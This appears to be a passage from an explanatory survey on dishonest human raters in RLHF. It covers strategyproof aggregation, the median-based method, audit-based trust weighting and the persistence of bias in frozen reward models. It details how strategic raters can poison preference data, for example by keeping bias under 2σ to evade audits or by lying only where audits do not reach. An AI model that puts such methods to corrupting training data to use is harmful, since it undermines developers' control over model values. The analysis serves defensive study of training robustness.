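A rater may vote dishonestly without malice, simply because it wants the model to suit its own tastes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that when raters disagree, fitting one reward to all their votes amounts to holding an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard training implicitly resembles the Borda count, which scores each candidate by how often voters rank it above the others. A rater who wants candidate A to win therefore has a reason to vote against A's closest rival, even when the rival is compared with a candidate the rater likes less.

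*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a training method can remove such incentives. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by voting as if they had different preferences, whatever the other raters do. The goal is to maximise the average of all raters' rewards.

One of the paper's examples shows why simple averaging is not strategyproof. The first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method picks A and each rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second rater likes it, their preferences on feature 2 cancel out. The method then picks B, which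 gives the first rater 0.75 and the second nothing.

A single rater can do much more damage when there are more raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting policy is almost worthless to the group.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward (10 percent with ten raters), even with unlimited votes. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. The fixed voter may disagree with everyone else, and both fixed candidates may be bad. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller if raters mostly agree.

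Kleine Buening and colleagues relax the requirement. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across the plausible medians.

Suppose five raters give length the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Both the average and the median are 0.5. If the last rater reports a weight of 5, the average rises to 1.32 but the median stays at 0.5. That rater could move the median only by reporting a weight below 0.5, which would lower the median and take it further from the 0.9 the rater wants.

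Under this method, a rater can gain only a small amount by lying, at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of votes per rater. The amount is larger if the rater's comparisons tell the company little about some of the policies it might choose. The loss of average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving aside logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the votes cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. For this guarantee to improve as raters join, the number of votes per rater has to grow faster than the square of the number of raters.

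The guarantees also assume that the policy can adjust each feature independently. A language model may not be able to do this, since more detailed answers are usually longer. The first term also assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join. But if two-thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 0 and the rest give it 3, the average is 1 and the median is 0, however many raters there are.

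Other ways of combining reports give different results. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that two parties can never gain by misreporting their preferences in one model of repeated retraining. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, instead designs incentives for the raters. It models effort as well as honesty, because careless votes can also spoil the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they consider often impractical.

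### Weighting raters by reliability

A company could instead give less weight to raters who have proved unreliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has two models of known quality answer the same prompt, and estimates how well a user judges from which answer they choose. This can identify careless users, but a strategic user could avoid detection by voting honestly on most comparisons and lying only about one subject. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) similarly criticizes existing schemes for adjusting weights because they largely assume honest reports.

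Comparing raters with one another also fails when most of them share a bias. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, February 2026) proposes checking them against an independent source instead. The learner occasionally audits an action by obtaining a trusted score z for it, such as a large penalty for breaking a safety rule. It then multiplies each rater's weight by exp(−η|y − z|), where y is the rater's numerical score for the action and η controls how quickly trust changes.

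Suppose eight raters are biased and two are honest, and the biased ones miss the trusted score by 1 more on average. If η is 0.5, then after 20 audits the eight biased raters together have less than 0.02 percent of the honest pair's weight. The biased raters lose nearly all their influence despite being the majority, because the audits supply outside information that the votes alone could not.

A strategic rater might reduce its bias to blend in. Let σ now be the average size of the audit's error, and suppose an honest rater reports the true reward, so its average loss is σ. If a strategic rater's scores differ from the true reward by δ on average, they differ from the audit by at least δ − σ. To keep its influence, the rater must do no worse than the honest one, so

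δ − σ ≤ σ, and therefore δ ≤ 2σ.

A rater who stays within this limit can still decide close cases with a bias of 2σ, so Ghasemi and Crowley go too far in concluding that such a rater is no longer effectively adversarial. A rater who raised one action's score by 2σ and lowered another's by the same amount could reverse a difference of up to 4σ between them. The limit also applies to an average, so a rater could be honest about most actions and lie heavily about a few.

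However, the limit is only an upper bound. If the audit's errors are symmetric and bell-shaped, a rater with any constant bias eventually loses weight to a perfectly accurate one. But honest raters also make random errors, and if these are as large as the audit's, a strategic rater with no random errors can keep a constant bias of about 1.2σ without losing weight to the honest raters.

The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the audit is right on average about the whole of the true reward and that at least some raters are honest. But Ghasemi and Crowley also describe the audit as a check on a few simple rules, because the true reward is too complex to write down. A rater can then lie about anything the rules don't cover.

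One of their experiments illustrates this gap. On a grid, 80 percent of raters praise a worthless "candy" square and also play down the danger of lava. The audit covers only lava, so the learner stops trusting these raters only because they understate its danger. If they told the truth about lava and lied only about candy, the audit would never catch them.

The method worked in this grid, in a simulated hopping robot and in bandit problems, but Ghasemi and Crowley did not test it on language models. They say its main limitation is that the rules must be designed by hand. A company could audit votes on factual questions or code, but it has no trusted score for matters of taste.

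### Why a frozen reward model does not forget

When an evaluator stops manipulating an online learner, honest feedback can gradually correct the learned values. A company that uses a separate reward model, however, often freezes it after fitting it to the votes, and the language model then continues to learn from the frozen model's rewards. If dishonest votes have reduced the gap between A and B to zero, all later rewards are based on that false gap. More training brings the language model closer to behaviour that earns a high reward from the frozen model, rather than to what honest raters want.

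Honest votes can help only if the company fits the reward model again. Suppose it originally collected 1,000 votes on A and B, with 37.5 percent from the group that always picks B. If it keeps the old votes and adds new ones from honest raters, it needs about 12,000 new votes to bring the gap back to within 10 percent of 1.39. If it knows when the manipulation took place, it can discard the old votes and estimate the gap correctly from far fewer new ones.

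DPO has no separate reward model, but the bias stays in the language model's own weights until the company trains the model on new votes.

Retraining in rounds can also make honest votes harder to collect. If the dishonest group supplies 45 percent of the votes in the table above, the trained model writes A 8 percent of the time. When the company then samples two answers to the same prompt, about 15 percent of pairs contain both A and B, compared with 50 percent before training. Raters therefore have fewer chances to correct the mistake, as when a creator who undervalues posting receives fewer honest reports. Each round also lets strategic raters see how the model has changed before they vote again.
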